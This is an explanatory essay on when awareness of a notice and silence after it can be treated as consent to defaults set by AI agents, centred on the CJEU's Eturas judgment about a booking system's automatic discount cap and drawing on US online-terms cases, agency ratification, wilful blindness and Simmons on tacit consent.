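# When Silence Counts as Consent: Presumed Awareness and the Duty to Object to Defaults Set by AI Systems

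## The question, and the Eturas case on a discount cap set by software

Suppose a retailer uses an AI system to choose suppliers and place orders. One morning the system posts a notice in its activity feed that from 2 pm it will exclude suppliers who ask to be paid within 30 days. None of the buyers who work with the system replies.

A supplier who loses the retailer's business that afternoon may want to know whether the buyers agreed to the exclusion. So may the retailer's directors, or a regulator checking whether anybody really supervises the system. The feed shows all of them that a message went out and no objection came back, but not whether any buyer read the message or what those who read it thought. To conclude that the buyers agreed, someone has to assume that they knew about the message (presumed awareness) and that their silence meant yes (tacit consent, or acquiescence). Both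 assumptions are fair in some situations and unfair in others, and it is hard to say which.

The retailer's system is an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser, a command line or, in this case, a purchasing system. The organisation that builds or supplies the agent is its *provider*. The retailer, which uses the agent in its own work, is the *deployer*. An *overseer* is a person whose job is to supervise what the agent does and who has the power to stop or change it; the head buyer might be one. The message in the feed is a *notice*, because it announces a rule to the people it affects. The exclusion of suppliers is a *default*, a setting that applies unless someone changes it.

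In the law of evidence, the *burden of proof* is the duty to prove a disputed point, and the side that bears it loses if it fails to do so. A *presumption* makes that duty easier to meet. If that side proves one fact, the court accepts a second fact as true unless the opponent disproves it. Suppose the excluded supplier sues the retailer and has to prove that the buyers knew about the rule. An outsider would struggle to prove that they saw the notice. With a presumption of awareness, the supplier only has to prove that the agent posted the notice, and the retailer then has to show that the buyers never saw it.

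Everyone in the example wants to establish or deny *endorsement*, which is agreement that justifies holding a person or organisation answerable for a measure as if it were their own. Two simple rules for identifying endorsement both have problems. The first treats every posted notice as known and every silence as agreement, so a provider could shift responsibility for any setting onto its customers by announcing it in a feed that nobody reads. The second accepts only explicit agreement, so a buyer who read the notice, liked the setting and profited from it for a year could disown it when a supplier complained.

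The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, faced a similar problem in *Eturas* (case C-74/14, decided on 21 January 2016) and adopted neither rule. *Eturas* was a cartel case from Lithuania about travel agencies, a shared booking system and a limit on discounts. A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit competition among themselves, for instance by fixing prices. In a looser form, called a "concerted practice", the firms knowingly coordinate their conduct without concluding an agreement. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids both.

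E-TURAS was ordinary booking software with no AI, and the people who ran it decided on the cap themselves, so the case applies to AI agents only by analogy. The analogy is weakened by the fact that the travel agencies were rivals facing fines, while the retailer's buyers are colleagues. But the sequence of events is very close to the invented retailer example, even in the hour at which the setting took effect, and the judges had to decide what silence after such a notice proves.

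### The message and the cap

The Court set out the facts in its judgment, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reprints in full. Eturas, a Lithuanian company, held the rights to the E-TURAS system and administered it. Travel agencies that bought a licence could sell package tours on their own websites, in a uniform format that Eturas set. Nothing in the licence contract allowed Eturas to change an agency's prices. Each agency had a password-protected account with a mailbox that worked like e-mail, in which a message stayed unread until somebody opened it.

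On 25 August 2009 the director of Eturas sent an e-mail titled "Vote" to "several travel agencies, or at least to one of them". The judgment is no more specific about who received it. The director asked for votes on whether to lower the online discount rate from 4% to between 1% and 3%.

Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator sent a message to at least two of the agencies through the internal mailboxes. The administrator wrote that, after an appraisal of the agencies' "statements, proposals and wishes", the system would allow online discounts of 0% to 3%. According to the message, the cap would help to preserve the amount of the commission and "normalise the conditions of competition". From 2 pm that day, the system would automatically reduce any higher discount to 3%. The administrator suggested that agencies which had publicised their discount rates change that information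 to match.

Eturas then changed the software to cap discounts at 3% by default. An agency could still give a customer a larger discount, but its staff had to take additional technical steps. An agency that never went above 3% had little reason to notice the change. After 27 August, the websites of eight agencies advertised a 3% discount, and a window during booking showed customers that it had been applied to their chosen package.

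One of the agencies went to the Lithuanian Competition Council, which opened an investigation in 2010. On 7 June 2012 the Council found that 30 agencies and Eturas had taken part in an anticompetitive practice from 27 August 2009 to the end of March 2010. The Lithuanian Competition Council (2012) listed fines for Eturas and 29 of the agencies. The thirtieth, 700LT, received immunity because it had been the first to supply the evidence. The fines totalled LTL 5,433,000, or roughly €1.5 million. The smallest was LTL 1,900, while Megaturas alone had to pay LTL 2,090,700. The cap on discounts was significant because, in the Council's view, discounts were essentially the only way these companies competed on price.

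### Did carrying on amount to taking part?

The Council accepted that the agencies had not met, telephoned or written to each other, as competitors in a textbook cartel do, but argued that the booking system had made such contact unnecessary. It said any agency using the system could reasonably assume that all the other users would also limit their discounts to 3%. By continuing to use the system without objecting, each agency let the others know that it would do the same. This removed the uncertainty about rivals' discounts that would otherwise have pushed agencies to offer larger ones. The Council also argued that a business has to be circumspect and cannot disregard messages about the tools it works with, which is close to a duty to read them.

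The agencies answered that the cap was a unilateral act by Eturas, for which they were not responsible. Some said that they had not received the message or had not read it. They said that E-TURAS brought in only a very small part of their turnover and that they had paid no attention to changes to the system. They had kept using it after the cap came in because no other system was available and developing their own would have cost too much. They also argued that the cap did not really restrict their discounts, since they could still grant extra loyalty discounts to individual clients.

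These defences challenge different parts of the Council's case. An agency that never opened the message denies that it knew about the cap. An agency with no other booking system to move to may well have known about the cap, but denies that staying meant agreeing. An agency that knew and agreed can still point to loyalty discounts to argue that the cap did not determine what customers paid.

The Vilnius District Administrative Court heard the case first. On 8 April 2013 it upheld the agencies' legal challenges in part and reduced the fines. According to the law firm COBALT's newsletter, *Competition Law News July*, the new total was LTL 2,320,979, less than half the original sum. Both sides appealed.

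The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania, which heard the appeals, had doubts both ways. The main evidence against the agencies was, in its words, "a mere presumption" that they had read the message, or should have, and had understood its consequences. Some agencies denied all knowledge. Others had sold their first tour through E-TURAS only after the software change, or had never sold one. But the agencies knew or ought to have known that their competitors used the same system, so they had good reason to read its messages carefully, and some admitted that they had known what this one contained.

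In January 2014 the Lithuanian court suspended the case and asked the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling. Under this procedure the Court of Justice interprets EU law, and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts. The Lithuanian judges' first question covered almost the whole dispute. Once an authority has proved that the administrator introduced a notice and a technical restriction into the system, may a court presume that the users knew or ought to have known of the notice, and that they tacitly approved the restriction by failing to oppose it? The judges also asked which factors a court should consider if the answer was no.

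### Three inferences, each open to rebuttal

The Court took the two questions together and separated the points that the Lithuanian judges had joined. One can read its answer as a chain of three inferences:

1. from the dispatch of the message, together with other evidence, to the agency's awareness of it;
2. from awareness without opposition to participation in the coordination;
3. from participation to conduct on the market, which in this case means the discounts that the agency gave.

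An agency can break the chain at any of these points, and the evidence it needs is different each time.

The Court began its analysis of awareness with the burden of proof. Under Regulation 1/2003, the EU law on enforcing the competition rules, the authority that alleges an infringement has to prove it. The regulation does not specify how judges should weigh the evidence or how much they should require, so national law governs both questions. But national law has to respect certain limits, and two of them are in tension in a case like this one.

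The first limit is the principle of effectiveness, under which national rules must not make it impossible or excessively difficult to enforce competition law. Judges usually have to infer a concerted practice from coincidences and *indicia*, or pieces of circumstantial evidence, so national courts must accept such evidence if it is objective and consistent. The second limit is the presumption of innocence, which Article 48(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The Court held that this presumption prevented the Lithuanian judges from inferring, merely because the message had been sent, that the agencies ought to have been aware of its content.

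The phrase "ought to have been aware" matters in that ruling. If the Court had held only that sending a message does not prove actual knowledge, the Council could still have argued that the agencies had a duty to read it and so should have known. The Court ruled out that argument too, at least where the authority's only evidence is that the message was sent.

Together with other objective and consistent indicia, the sending of the message may still justify a presumption that an agency knew its content from that day. The agency must have a realistic chance to rebut this presumption, and a court may not demand "excessive or unrealistic steps" from it. The Court said an agency could prove, for example, that it did not receive the message, that it did not look at the relevant section of the system, or that it looked only after some time had passed. Proof of late reading would presumably only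 shorten an agency's involvement, since an agency that opened the message in November knew about the cap from then on.

The Court left open which further evidence is enough. Advocate General Szpunar, who gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled, had proposed a more demanding standard for the agencies. Bristows' *The unseen risks of e-commerce* (2015) summarised it as allowing a court to infer awareness if a "reasonably attentive and prudent economic operator" would have become aware of the notice. The judgment does not include this test.

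The second inference rests on older cases about meetings. If a company attends a meeting where its rivals agree on an unlawful plan, and does not clearly oppose it, EU courts treat its presence as a sign of collusion. They do so because, as the Court repeated in *Eturas*, a company that tacitly approves such a plan, without publicly distancing itself or reporting it to the authorities, encourages the others to continue and makes the infringement harder to discover. On this reasoning, the company's silence causes harm even if it privately disagrees with the plan.

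In *Eturas*, a message announcing a discount cap appeared only in the "Notices" section of the system and, without any meeting or express reply from the agencies, a technical restriction then put the cap into effect. The Court held that these circumstances could justify a finding of concertation between the agencies that were aware of the message, and that a court could regard those agencies as having tacitly assented. The coordination was thus between the agencies themselves, each of which had learned something about what its competitors would do and had not objected.

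The Court held that if the authority cannot establish that an agency knew of the message, it cannot infer participation from the mere existence of a technical restriction, unless other objective and consistent indicia show that the agency tacitly assented. The cap alone does not show assent because the software applied it to everybody who did not take the extra steps. An agency that welcomed the cap and an agency that had never heard of it would both have sold tours at up to 3% off and said nothing, so the authority could not distinguish them by their sales records. *The E-turas case*, a commentary on the judgment, singled out the importance the Court gave to awareness, partly because the presumption of participation does not arise without it.

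An agency that did know can still rebut the second inference. In cartel law, a company usually does this by *distancing* itself, which means making clear to the others that it does not take part in the arrangement. It can also report the arrangement to the authorities. Distancing is straightforward after a meeting, because everyone knows who was there, but a user of E-TURAS could not know who else had received the message. The Court therefore did not require an agency to inform all its competitors, and allowed the national court to accept a clear and express objection to the system's administrator.

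This partly answers the agencies that said they had no alternative to E-TURAS. The Court did not list dependence on the system among the ways of rebutting the presumption. But an agency that could not leave could still write to the administrator, and under the Court's approach a clear letter might have been enough. That asks much less of a small business than giving up its booking software. It may still be too much to ask of someone who fears the consequences of objecting, a situation the Court did not have to consider.

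The third inference comes from the definition of a concerted practice, which requires that firms coordinated, that they later acted on the market, and that the coordination caused this conduct. An authority would struggle to prove that causal link for each firm and each sale, so EU law presumes it. If firms have exchanged information and remain active on the market, a court assumes that they take the information into account when they decide what to do. The Court had already confirmed this in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009).

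In *Eturas*, staff could get around the cap, so an agency could rebut the presumption of causation with evidence that it systematically applied a discount above 3%. An agency might therefore read the message, say nothing, take the additional steps needed to exceed the cap whenever it made a sale, and still escape liability because its conduct contradicted the plan. The word "systematically" suggests that an occasional loyalty discount would not be enough. The agencies that had sold nothing through E-TURAS had no conduct on the system for the coordination to influence. That ought to count in their favour at this stage, although the Court did not deal with their situation separately.

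The first and third presumptions also belong to different bodies of law. The Court treated the presumption of causation as part of Article 101(1), so every court in the EU has to apply it. National rules of evidence determine whether a message proves awareness, within the limits set by the principle of effectiveness and the presumption of innocence. Judges in two member states could therefore legitimately disagree about whether recipients of the same notice knew what was in it.

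### What happened to the agencies

The case went back to the Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania, which gave its final judgment on 2 May 2016. According to the court's summary, *SACL has rendered a decision in the travel agencies' case* (2016), the judges examined the evidence agency by agency. They asked whether each agency had admitted that it knew about the cap while the cap was in force. If it had not, they looked for other signs of knowledge, such as evidence that the agency had lowered its discount after learning of the restriction. They then asked whether the agencies that knew had withdrawn from the coordination, for example by systematically giving additional discounts.

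They then sorted the agencies into three groups:

- agencies that knew about the cap and did not oppose it;
- agencies that knew about the cap and opposed it;
- agencies for which the Competition Council had not gathered enough evidence of knowledge.

The court lifted the fines on the agencies that had opposed the cap and on those the Council had not shown knew about it. It upheld the infringement finding only against agencies that knew and stayed silent.

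TopTravel, one of the agencies that opposed the discount cap, had expressly objected through its director and ended its contract with Eturas. The Lithuanian court held that TopTravel had thereby distanced itself, and annulled its fine of almost €40,000, according to Sulija Partners (2016), the law firm that represented the company. TopTravel did more than the Court of Justice had required, because it both objected and left, so its success does not show how the Lithuanian judges would have treated an agency that sent a short protest and kept selling.

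The agencies in the last group won for another reason. The judges found that the Council had failed to prove that these agencies knew of the cap. They did not find that the agencies were ignorant of it, and some may have read the message on the day it arrived. The burden of proof works this way when a decision can end in a fine. The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania's later survey of its own case law, *Lietuvos vyriausiojo administracinio teismo praktikos bylose dėl sankcijų už konkurencijos teisės pažeidimus* (2018), draws the general rule from the court's *Eturas* judgment. The Council has to produce precise and consistent evidence of an infringement, and any remaining doubt about a company's responsibility benefits the company. For a concerted practice, the Council has to gather sufficient evidence that each company took part.

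The survey also contains an earlier decision that draws the same distinction between whether an arrangement is unlawful and whether each company in it is answerable. Three banks had each contracted to buy certain services from a single supplier. The contracts harmed competition only through their combined effect, and a bank might not have known what the other two had signed, let alone in what volumes. In April 2014 the court cancelled the finding against the banks because the Council had not proved that they understood, or could have understood and controlled, the effect of their contracts on competition. The judges added that this did not make the contracts harmless.

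The appeal went badly for the travel agencies that had known about the cap and kept quiet. The Vilnius District Administrative Court had reduced fines, but the Supreme Administrative Court found no mitigating circumstances, granted the Lithuanian Competition Council's appeal in part and revised some participating agencies' reduced fines. The Council presented the result as a victory and said the court had "restored" fines, although the court also reduced them for some companies. It reported that the judges had dropped the charges against "several" agencies for lack of evidence that they knew about the cap.

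It is less certain how much the outcome reveals about proof of awareness. Lawrance and Linsner (2017), two practising competition lawyers, pointed out in their comment *Eturas* that some of the agencies had admitted their knowledge. They thought it remained unclear what evidence can trigger the presumption when a company admits nothing.

Eturas itself had no comparable defence because, as Lawrance and Linsner observed, a party that initiates the terms cannot plead that it was unaware of them. The court found that Eturas had arranged the cap and introduced it into the system, and confirmed that it had infringed the law even though it sold no tours in competition with the agencies. The Council had nevertheless fined Eturas only LTL 51,100, less than one per cent of the total and about a fortieth of Megaturas's fine. It had set the fines partly by the value of each company's related sales, so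 the company that wrote the default can owe far less than a company that sold under it.

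## When a person counts as knowing about a notice

The outcome for each travel agency in *Eturas* depended on whether it knew about the discount cap. Lawyers use "knowledge" for three situations, and the retailer's buyers could be in any of them.

A buyer who opens the notice and reads that the AI agent will exclude certain suppliers has *actual knowledge* of the rule. A second buyer is supposed to check the feed every morning and forgets. Lawyers call this *constructive knowledge*, because the buyer does not know about the rule but ought to. A third buyer hears from a colleague that the agent is probably about to drop some suppliers, and mutes the feed to be able to say later that no notice ever appeared. Courts often treat this deliberate avoidance of knowledge, called *wilful blindness*, as equivalent to actual knowledge.

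Constructive knowledge differs from the other kinds because it describes what a careful person would have learned, whatever this buyer actually knew. That makes it a natural basis for blaming someone for carelessness but a weaker basis for inferring endorsement, since a buyer who forgot to check the feed has not agreed to anything.

### The disagreement in Eturas

Advocate General Szpunar would have presumed awareness whenever a reasonably attentive and prudent business would have noticed the message. The Court of Justice, however, refused to infer awareness merely because the message had been sent (paragraphs 39 to 41 of the judgment).

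Both positions make awareness a condition of liability, but they differ on how to prove it. The Lithuanian Competition Council's *Advocate General Delivers Opinion on Travel Agencies Case* quotes Szpunar's proposed answer, which covers only companies that "become aware of that illicit initiative" and keep using the system without distancing themselves. Szpunar would have accepted the likely behaviour of an imaginary careful business as evidence of what a real agency knew.

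Suppose an agency earned one per cent of its turnover through E-TURAS and says that it never looked at the mailbox. Under Szpunar's test, a judge would ask how often a careful agency with so little business on the system would check its messages. If it would check every week, the judge would start by presuming that the agency knew. Under the Court's approach, the Competition Council would first have to produce evidence beyond the fact that the message was sent, and the agency could then respond by proving that it did not look.

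Jones Day's *EU Court Considers Antitrust Liability for Failing to React*, a law firm's note on the Opinion, lists the facts from which Szpunar inferred a tacit agreement:

- all the agencies had received the notice;
- each knew that the others had received it;
- each could infer that the others would comply with the cap;
- most of those that had offered larger discounts reduced them to 3%.

Szpunar also gave weight to the earlier consultation and to Eturas's ability to enforce the cap automatically. Jones Day thought this too strict on agencies that had taken no part in the consultation or said they had not read the notice. The list also has a factual weakness, because the judgment records that the administrator sent the message to "at least two" of the agencies, which does not show that all of them were sent it.

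The Court's wording caused a different problem because, as Heinemann and Gebicka pointed out in *Can Computers Form Cartels*, the judges repeatedly used "were aware" and "ought to have been aware" together, as if the difference did not matter. The Court required awareness in the first part of its final answer, but in the second part it said that dispatch alone is not enough evidence that the agencies "ought to have been aware". A competition authority could take this to mean that, with better evidence, it may fine a company for what the company should have known.

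Heinemann and Gebicka rejected that reading because a concerted practice exists only where firms *knowingly* replace competition with cooperation. An agency that overlooked the message through negligence has therefore not taken part in one. They wrote, "Tacit acquiescence also has to be conscious." Lawrance and Linsner also read the judgment as requiring actual knowledge. Paragraph 45 supports them, because it requires separate proof of tacit assent where an authority can show that the technical cap existed but not that the agency was aware of the message.

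Circumstantial evidence can prove actual knowledge, even without a confession or a witness who saw the person read the notice. The title of the E-TURAS message, reproduced in the judgment, announced a cut in online discounts to between 0% and 3%. If the mailbox listed messages by title, as e-mail programs do, anyone who glanced at the list learned most of the content without opening the message. Leaving it unopened therefore does not fully prove that an agency was unaware of the cut. Heinemann and Gebicka also noted that an agency may find it difficult to prove that it did not know something.

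### Conspicuous notice on websites

American courts accept constructive knowledge much more readily when deciding whether a website's terms bind a user. Under California law, a contract requires "actual or constructive notice" of the terms and a sign of assent. For constructive notice, judges ask what a "reasonably prudent Internet user" would have seen. This user resembles Szpunar's prudent business, but the judges mostly examine the screen.

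An early and influential example is the Second Circuit's decision in *Specht v. Netscape Commc'ns Corp* (2002). Netscape offered a free program called SmartDownload, which users downloaded by clicking a button at or near the bottom of the screen. The only mention of licence terms was below the button, and users had to scroll down to see it. They then had to follow two links to reach the terms, which included a clause sending disputes to private arbitration instead of court. By contrast, Netscape showed users the licence for its browser, Communicator, and did not let them finish installing it until they clicked "Yes".

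The Second Circuit held that downloading SmartDownload did not show agreement to its terms, because a reasonably prudent user would not have learned of them before downloading. The judges observed that an onlooker would have seen each user click the button. But the click would have looked the same whether the user had studied the licence or did not know it existed.

In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set out a two-part test for terms that a user can reach through a link but does not have to open. The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must then do something that unambiguously shows assent. The notice failed because it was in tiny grey type that the judges found barely legible, and the links were underlined but the same grey as the text around them.

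The Ninth Circuit applied this test in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Katherine Chabolla had bought a trial subscription from ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. Before paying, she went through three screens, each with a link to the terms of use. The majority found the first notice inconspicuous because it was below a "Sign up with Facebook" button, where someone signing up by e-mail had no reason to look. It did not decide whether the other two were conspicuous enough, because neither screen made clear that pressing the button meant accepting the terms. It also rejected the argument that the three notices together must have been enough, since each was faulty.

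Judge Bybee dissented and found all three notices conspicuous. The judges disagreed about the same screenshots, which shows how little certainty the imaginary prudent user provides. Courts have split in other cases too. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected another company's terms in April 2025, in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, while one of its judges urged the court to adopt a "more sensical approach". The Fourth Circuit enforced a website's terms in *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream* (2025). IP & Media Law Updates' *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* concluded from the three cases that the visual design of the sign-up screen probably decides the result. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes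 a later case against ClassPass about credits that customers could not redeem. The trial judge in that case found a binding agreement despite the Ninth Circuit's insistence on exacting scrutiny.

Constructive knowledge is more acceptable in the website cases than in *Eturas* for two reasons. The website cases concern whether a contract exists, and nobody faces a fine, so the presumption of innocence does not apply. The company relying on the notice must also show that it designed the notice properly. A provider that posts a new purchasing rule as the fortieth item in a feed would struggle to show this. But the provider could be helped by the fact that the retailer's buyers use the system every day, because the Ninth Circuit expects people in a continuing relationship to look out for terms more than one-time customers do.

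EU law also puts a duty on the sender in some settings. A year after *Eturas*, the Court of Justice decided a case about BAWAG, an Austrian bank that announced changes to its account terms through a mailbox inside its online banking site. EU Law Radar's *Case C-375/15, BAWAG* explains that the parties disputed whether this satisfied a directive requiring banks to communicate on "durable media". The Court held that leaving a message in such a mailbox is not enough if the bank does nothing else to alert the customer. Lexgo's *The CJEU imposes strict conditions on the use of an integrated mailbox* (2017) lists a text message or an e-mail to the customer's private address as examples of such an alert. The E-TURAS mailbox worked in much the same way, and an alert outside the system would have made it much harder for an agency to claim it did not know about a message.

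### Approving something after the event

People sometimes learn only afterwards that someone has acted on their behalf. Suppose an employee without authority signs a contract to buy goods. The employer can *ratify* the contract, which means adopting it later, with the same effect as if the employee had been authorised from the start. Ratification can happen through conduct alone, so an employer who keeps the goods and sells them may have ratified the purchase.

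The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential statement of US law on acting for others, limits this in § 4.06, under which a ratification does not bind someone who made it without knowing the material facts of the original act. The section was written for human representatives and organisations, and the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the section applies to an AI agent only by analogy. It is still useful because it separates knowing that something happened from knowing what it involved.

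The retailer's AI agent might buy 5,000 winter coats and, in the same contract, promise to buy coats from nobody else for two years. If the head buyer sees "coat order placed" in the feed and puts the coats on sale, the head buyer knows about the order but not the exclusivity clause, which is plainly a material fact. By the logic of § 4.06, selling the coats would not amount to approving the clause. The retailer might still owe the supplier something on other grounds, such as having given the agent the power to conclude contracts.

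Under an official comment to § 4.06, if someone knows facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, and ratifies without investigating, a court may conclude that they accepted the risk of being wrong. If the feed had said "coat order placed, special conditions apply", the head buyer could hardly complain about the exclusivity clause after approving the order without reading it. The comment uses a reasonable-person standard, as Szpunar did, but applies it only to someone who has actually seen a warning sign and then chosen not to investigate.

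### How much changed behaviour proves

When people have not admitted knowing about a notice, an investigator often has to infer awareness from what they did after it was issued. The strength of that inference depends on how much more common the behaviour is among people who read the notice than among people who did not.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. A notice goes to 1,000 people, and 30% of them read it. Afterwards, 80% of the readers change their behaviour in the way that the notice describes. So do 20% of the non-readers, for unrelated reasons. That gives 240 readers and 140 non-readers among the 380 people who changed. The probability that a person who changed had read the notice is:

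(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

The changed behaviour raises the probability of awareness from 30% to about 63%. That might be enough in a civil court that requires only that awareness be more likely than not. This evidence is much too weak to justify a fine, because more than a third of the people punished would never have read the notice.

Now suppose that the software changes everyone's behaviour by default. All 300 readers and all 700 non-readers behave as the notice describes, so the behaviour is no evidence of awareness, and the probability that any one of them read the notice stays at 30%. A default can have nearly the same result without affecting everybody. If 80% of readers and 75% of non-readers change their behaviour, the probability that someone who changed had read the notice rises only to about 31%.

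The share of people who read such notices also matters. If only 5% of recipients read the feed and the original 80% and 20% still apply, changed behaviour raises the probability of awareness from 5% to about 17%. An investigator who sees a buyer comply with a notice in such a feed should still think the buyer probably never saw it.

By the same reasoning, one of Szpunar's facts is weak evidence that agencies knew about the cap. Most agencies that had offered larger discounts went down to 3% after the message, but the software reduced those discounts automatically, so agencies that had never heard of the cap would have gone down to 3% as well. The advertisements for a 3% discount on eight agencies' websites could be better evidence. The administrator had suggested that agencies update their published rates, and if an agency's staff rewrote an advertisement by hand, they probably knew about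 the cap. If E-TURAS generated the advertisements, they are no better evidence than the automatic reductions.

Resisting a default can be the clearest sign that someone knew about it. An agency that regularly took the extra technical steps to give discounts above 3% must at least have noticed the restriction, whether or not it had read the message. Yet the Court accepted systematic larger discounts as a defence, so the same conduct can be evidence both that someone knew about a default and that they did not go along with it.

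### What an AI agent's log can prove

A system like the retailer's can record far more about its notices than the Competition Council had as evidence, but each kind of record could still have an innocent explanation.

| Record | What it supports | How it could arise without awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice sent or posted | The information was available | Nobody looked at the feed |
| Notice displayed | The text was on someone's screen | The user was working in another part of the screen, or had left the desk |
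| Notice opened | Someone or something used the account to call up the text | A colleague shared the account, or an AI assistant opened the message to summarise it |
| Notice scrolled to the end | The whole text passed across the screen | The user was looking for the button at the bottom |
| Acknowledgement clicked | The user responded to a message | The user clicked out of habit, or the button did not mention the rule |
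| Rule discussed, edited or overridden | The user knew at least part of the content | The user learned of the rule elsewhere, perhaps much later |

The first five records roughly follow the way American courts rank online agreements. The weakest is the "browsewrap", where a website treats mere browsing as acceptance, and the Ninth Circuit noted that courts consistently decline to enforce it. Next is the "sign-in wrap" that ClassPass used, which links to the terms but doesn't require users to open them. With a "clickwrap", users see the terms in a pop-up and click to accept them, and courts routinely enforce these agreements. A "scrollwrap" gives the strongest notice because users have to scroll through all the terms before they can click.

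That ranking measures whether people had a fair chance to read, so it works better for constructive knowledge than for actual knowledge. A court may hold a user to a licence even if they scrolled through it in two seconds and clicked "I agree" without taking in a word. But two seconds of scrolling is poor evidence that an overseer actually knew an AI agent had started excluding suppliers. The difference between the two kinds of knowledge matters more once we consider measurements of how carefully people read permission prompts.

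The last row of the table is the most useful because it depends on content. A buyer who writes "does the 30-day rule apply to the flower growers?" or adds an exception for one supplier shows awareness of the rule more clearly than any click could. A log entry that the AI agent applied the rule to 200 orders is evidence that the default was operating, but not that the buyers knew about it, even if the orders went out under their names.

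Under *Eturas*, an agency could show that it looked at the message only some time after it was sent, so a log should record when each person first opened or discussed a notice. The log should also keep the version they saw, because if the provider later extends the notice to another category of suppliers, an earlier "opened" record is not evidence that anyone knew about the extension.

In *Eturas*, the company of that name was best placed to know which messages agencies had opened, but it had its own reasons to portray the cap as something the agencies wanted. A provider of an AI agent may be in a similar position if it wants its customer to take the blame. It would be fair to require a party that controls the logging, and wants to prove awareness, to produce more than a record that the notice was sent. Otherwise the party could benefit from never having recorded who opened it.

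### The incentive not to read

The obvious objection to requiring actual knowledge is that it rewards people for not reading. A buyer who reads the feed every morning risks being held responsible for everything in it, while a colleague who never logs in can plead ignorance. A retailer might prefer that its staff not look. The Competition Council's argument that a business cannot disregard messages about its tools would remove the advantage of not reading, but the Court's ruling restores at least part of that advantage.

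The law usually responds to deliberate ignorance with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The US Supreme Court explained the doctrine in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, using a model bought in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any US patents, without mentioning that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer found no infringement. The Court held that Pentalpha could not escape liability by claiming that it did not know about SEB's patent.

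The Court held that to be wilfully blind, a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Carelessness and recklessness do not qualify. The buyer who muted the feed after hearing about the exclusions probably meets both conditions. A buyer who muted it months earlier because it produced 200 messages a day does not, even if one of those messages was important.

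In *Eturas*, the Court of Justice did not rule on whether a business that deliberately avoids reading a notice counts as knowing about it. Suppose a travel agency received the e-mail titled "Vote", saw a message about reducing the discount appear in its mailbox two days later, and told its staff not to open it. It would be hard to believe that the agency had no idea what the message was about. Lawrance and Linsner warned businesses that turning a blind eye "could not be guaranteed to avoid liability".

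Wilful blindness does not cover people who never bother to look, but the law can impose a duty to monitor on them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, and management received warnings that never reached the directors. The directors could not defend themselves by saying that nobody had told them, because the claim was that they had failed to set up a way of being told.

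A duty like this removes much of the incentive to stay ignorant, and enforcing it does not require treating the ignorant person as having agreed. The Blue Bell directors faced a claim for poor oversight that did not depend on their having approved of contaminated ice cream. Similarly, a head buyer whose job includes checking the feed can be held responsible for neglecting it, and the retailer can be held responsible for giving nobody that job. In either case, the supplier or regulator does not have to show that anyone endorsed the exclusion.

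A person with no duty to monitor and no particular suspicion still has some incentive not to read notices, and proving that someone had a suspicion is often difficult. But a rule that treats every posted notice as known gives providers an incentive to bury important ones. A provider could post hundreds of notices a day, put the important one among them, and have buyers presumed aware of them all. The provider decides how many notices to send and how prominently to display them, so it can usually fix that problem with less effort than a buyer would need to read everything.

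## When silence counts as agreement

Suppose the head buyer admits to having read and understood the notice about the supplier exclusion but did not respond. Awareness is no longer in dispute, but the excluded supplier and the head buyer can still disagree about what the silence meant. The supplier takes it as agreement, while the head buyer replies that people often read messages without agreeing to what is in them.

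Much of the philosophy on when silence counts as agreement is about governments. In the seventeenth century John Locke argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there or even travels on its roads tacitly consents to its government. Simmons (1979) rejected that argument in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* and, in the process, worked out what silent consent would require.

### Consent at a board meeting

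Simmons imagines a company chairman who ends a board meeting by announcing that the next one will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance is mandatory. The chairman asks if there are any objections, and nobody speaks. According to Simmons, the members have consented to the change and are now obliged to attend on Tuesday. The word "tacit" describes only how they consented, and their silence binds them as firmly as saying "aye" would have.

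Silence has this effect under five conditions:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. There is a definite period of reasonable length for objections, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The accepted way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

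The first three conditions exclude silence caused by confusion about what is happening, how to object or how long there is to decide. The fourth would fail if board members could object only by turning a perfect back handspring, and the fifth if the chairman had objectors dismissed and imprisoned. But a member who keeps quiet merely out of nervousness, or for fear of losing a lift to the station, has still consented. Simmons concedes that the fifth condition is open to dispute, because one could say instead that a terrified person consents but the consent does not bind. On either view, the person has no obligation.

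The message about the discount cap in *Eturas* largely fails this test. It went out less than two hours before the cap took effect and announced a decision without inviting objections. An agency that read it had little reason to think anyone was waiting for an answer. The earlier "Vote" e-mail did ask for a response, but it may have reached only one agency. On Simmons's account, most agencies that knew about the cap probably did not consent to it that afternoon, although the Court of Justice was willing to say such agencies had tacitly assented. If the Court was right to hold them answerable, it must be for a reason other than consent in Simmons's sense.

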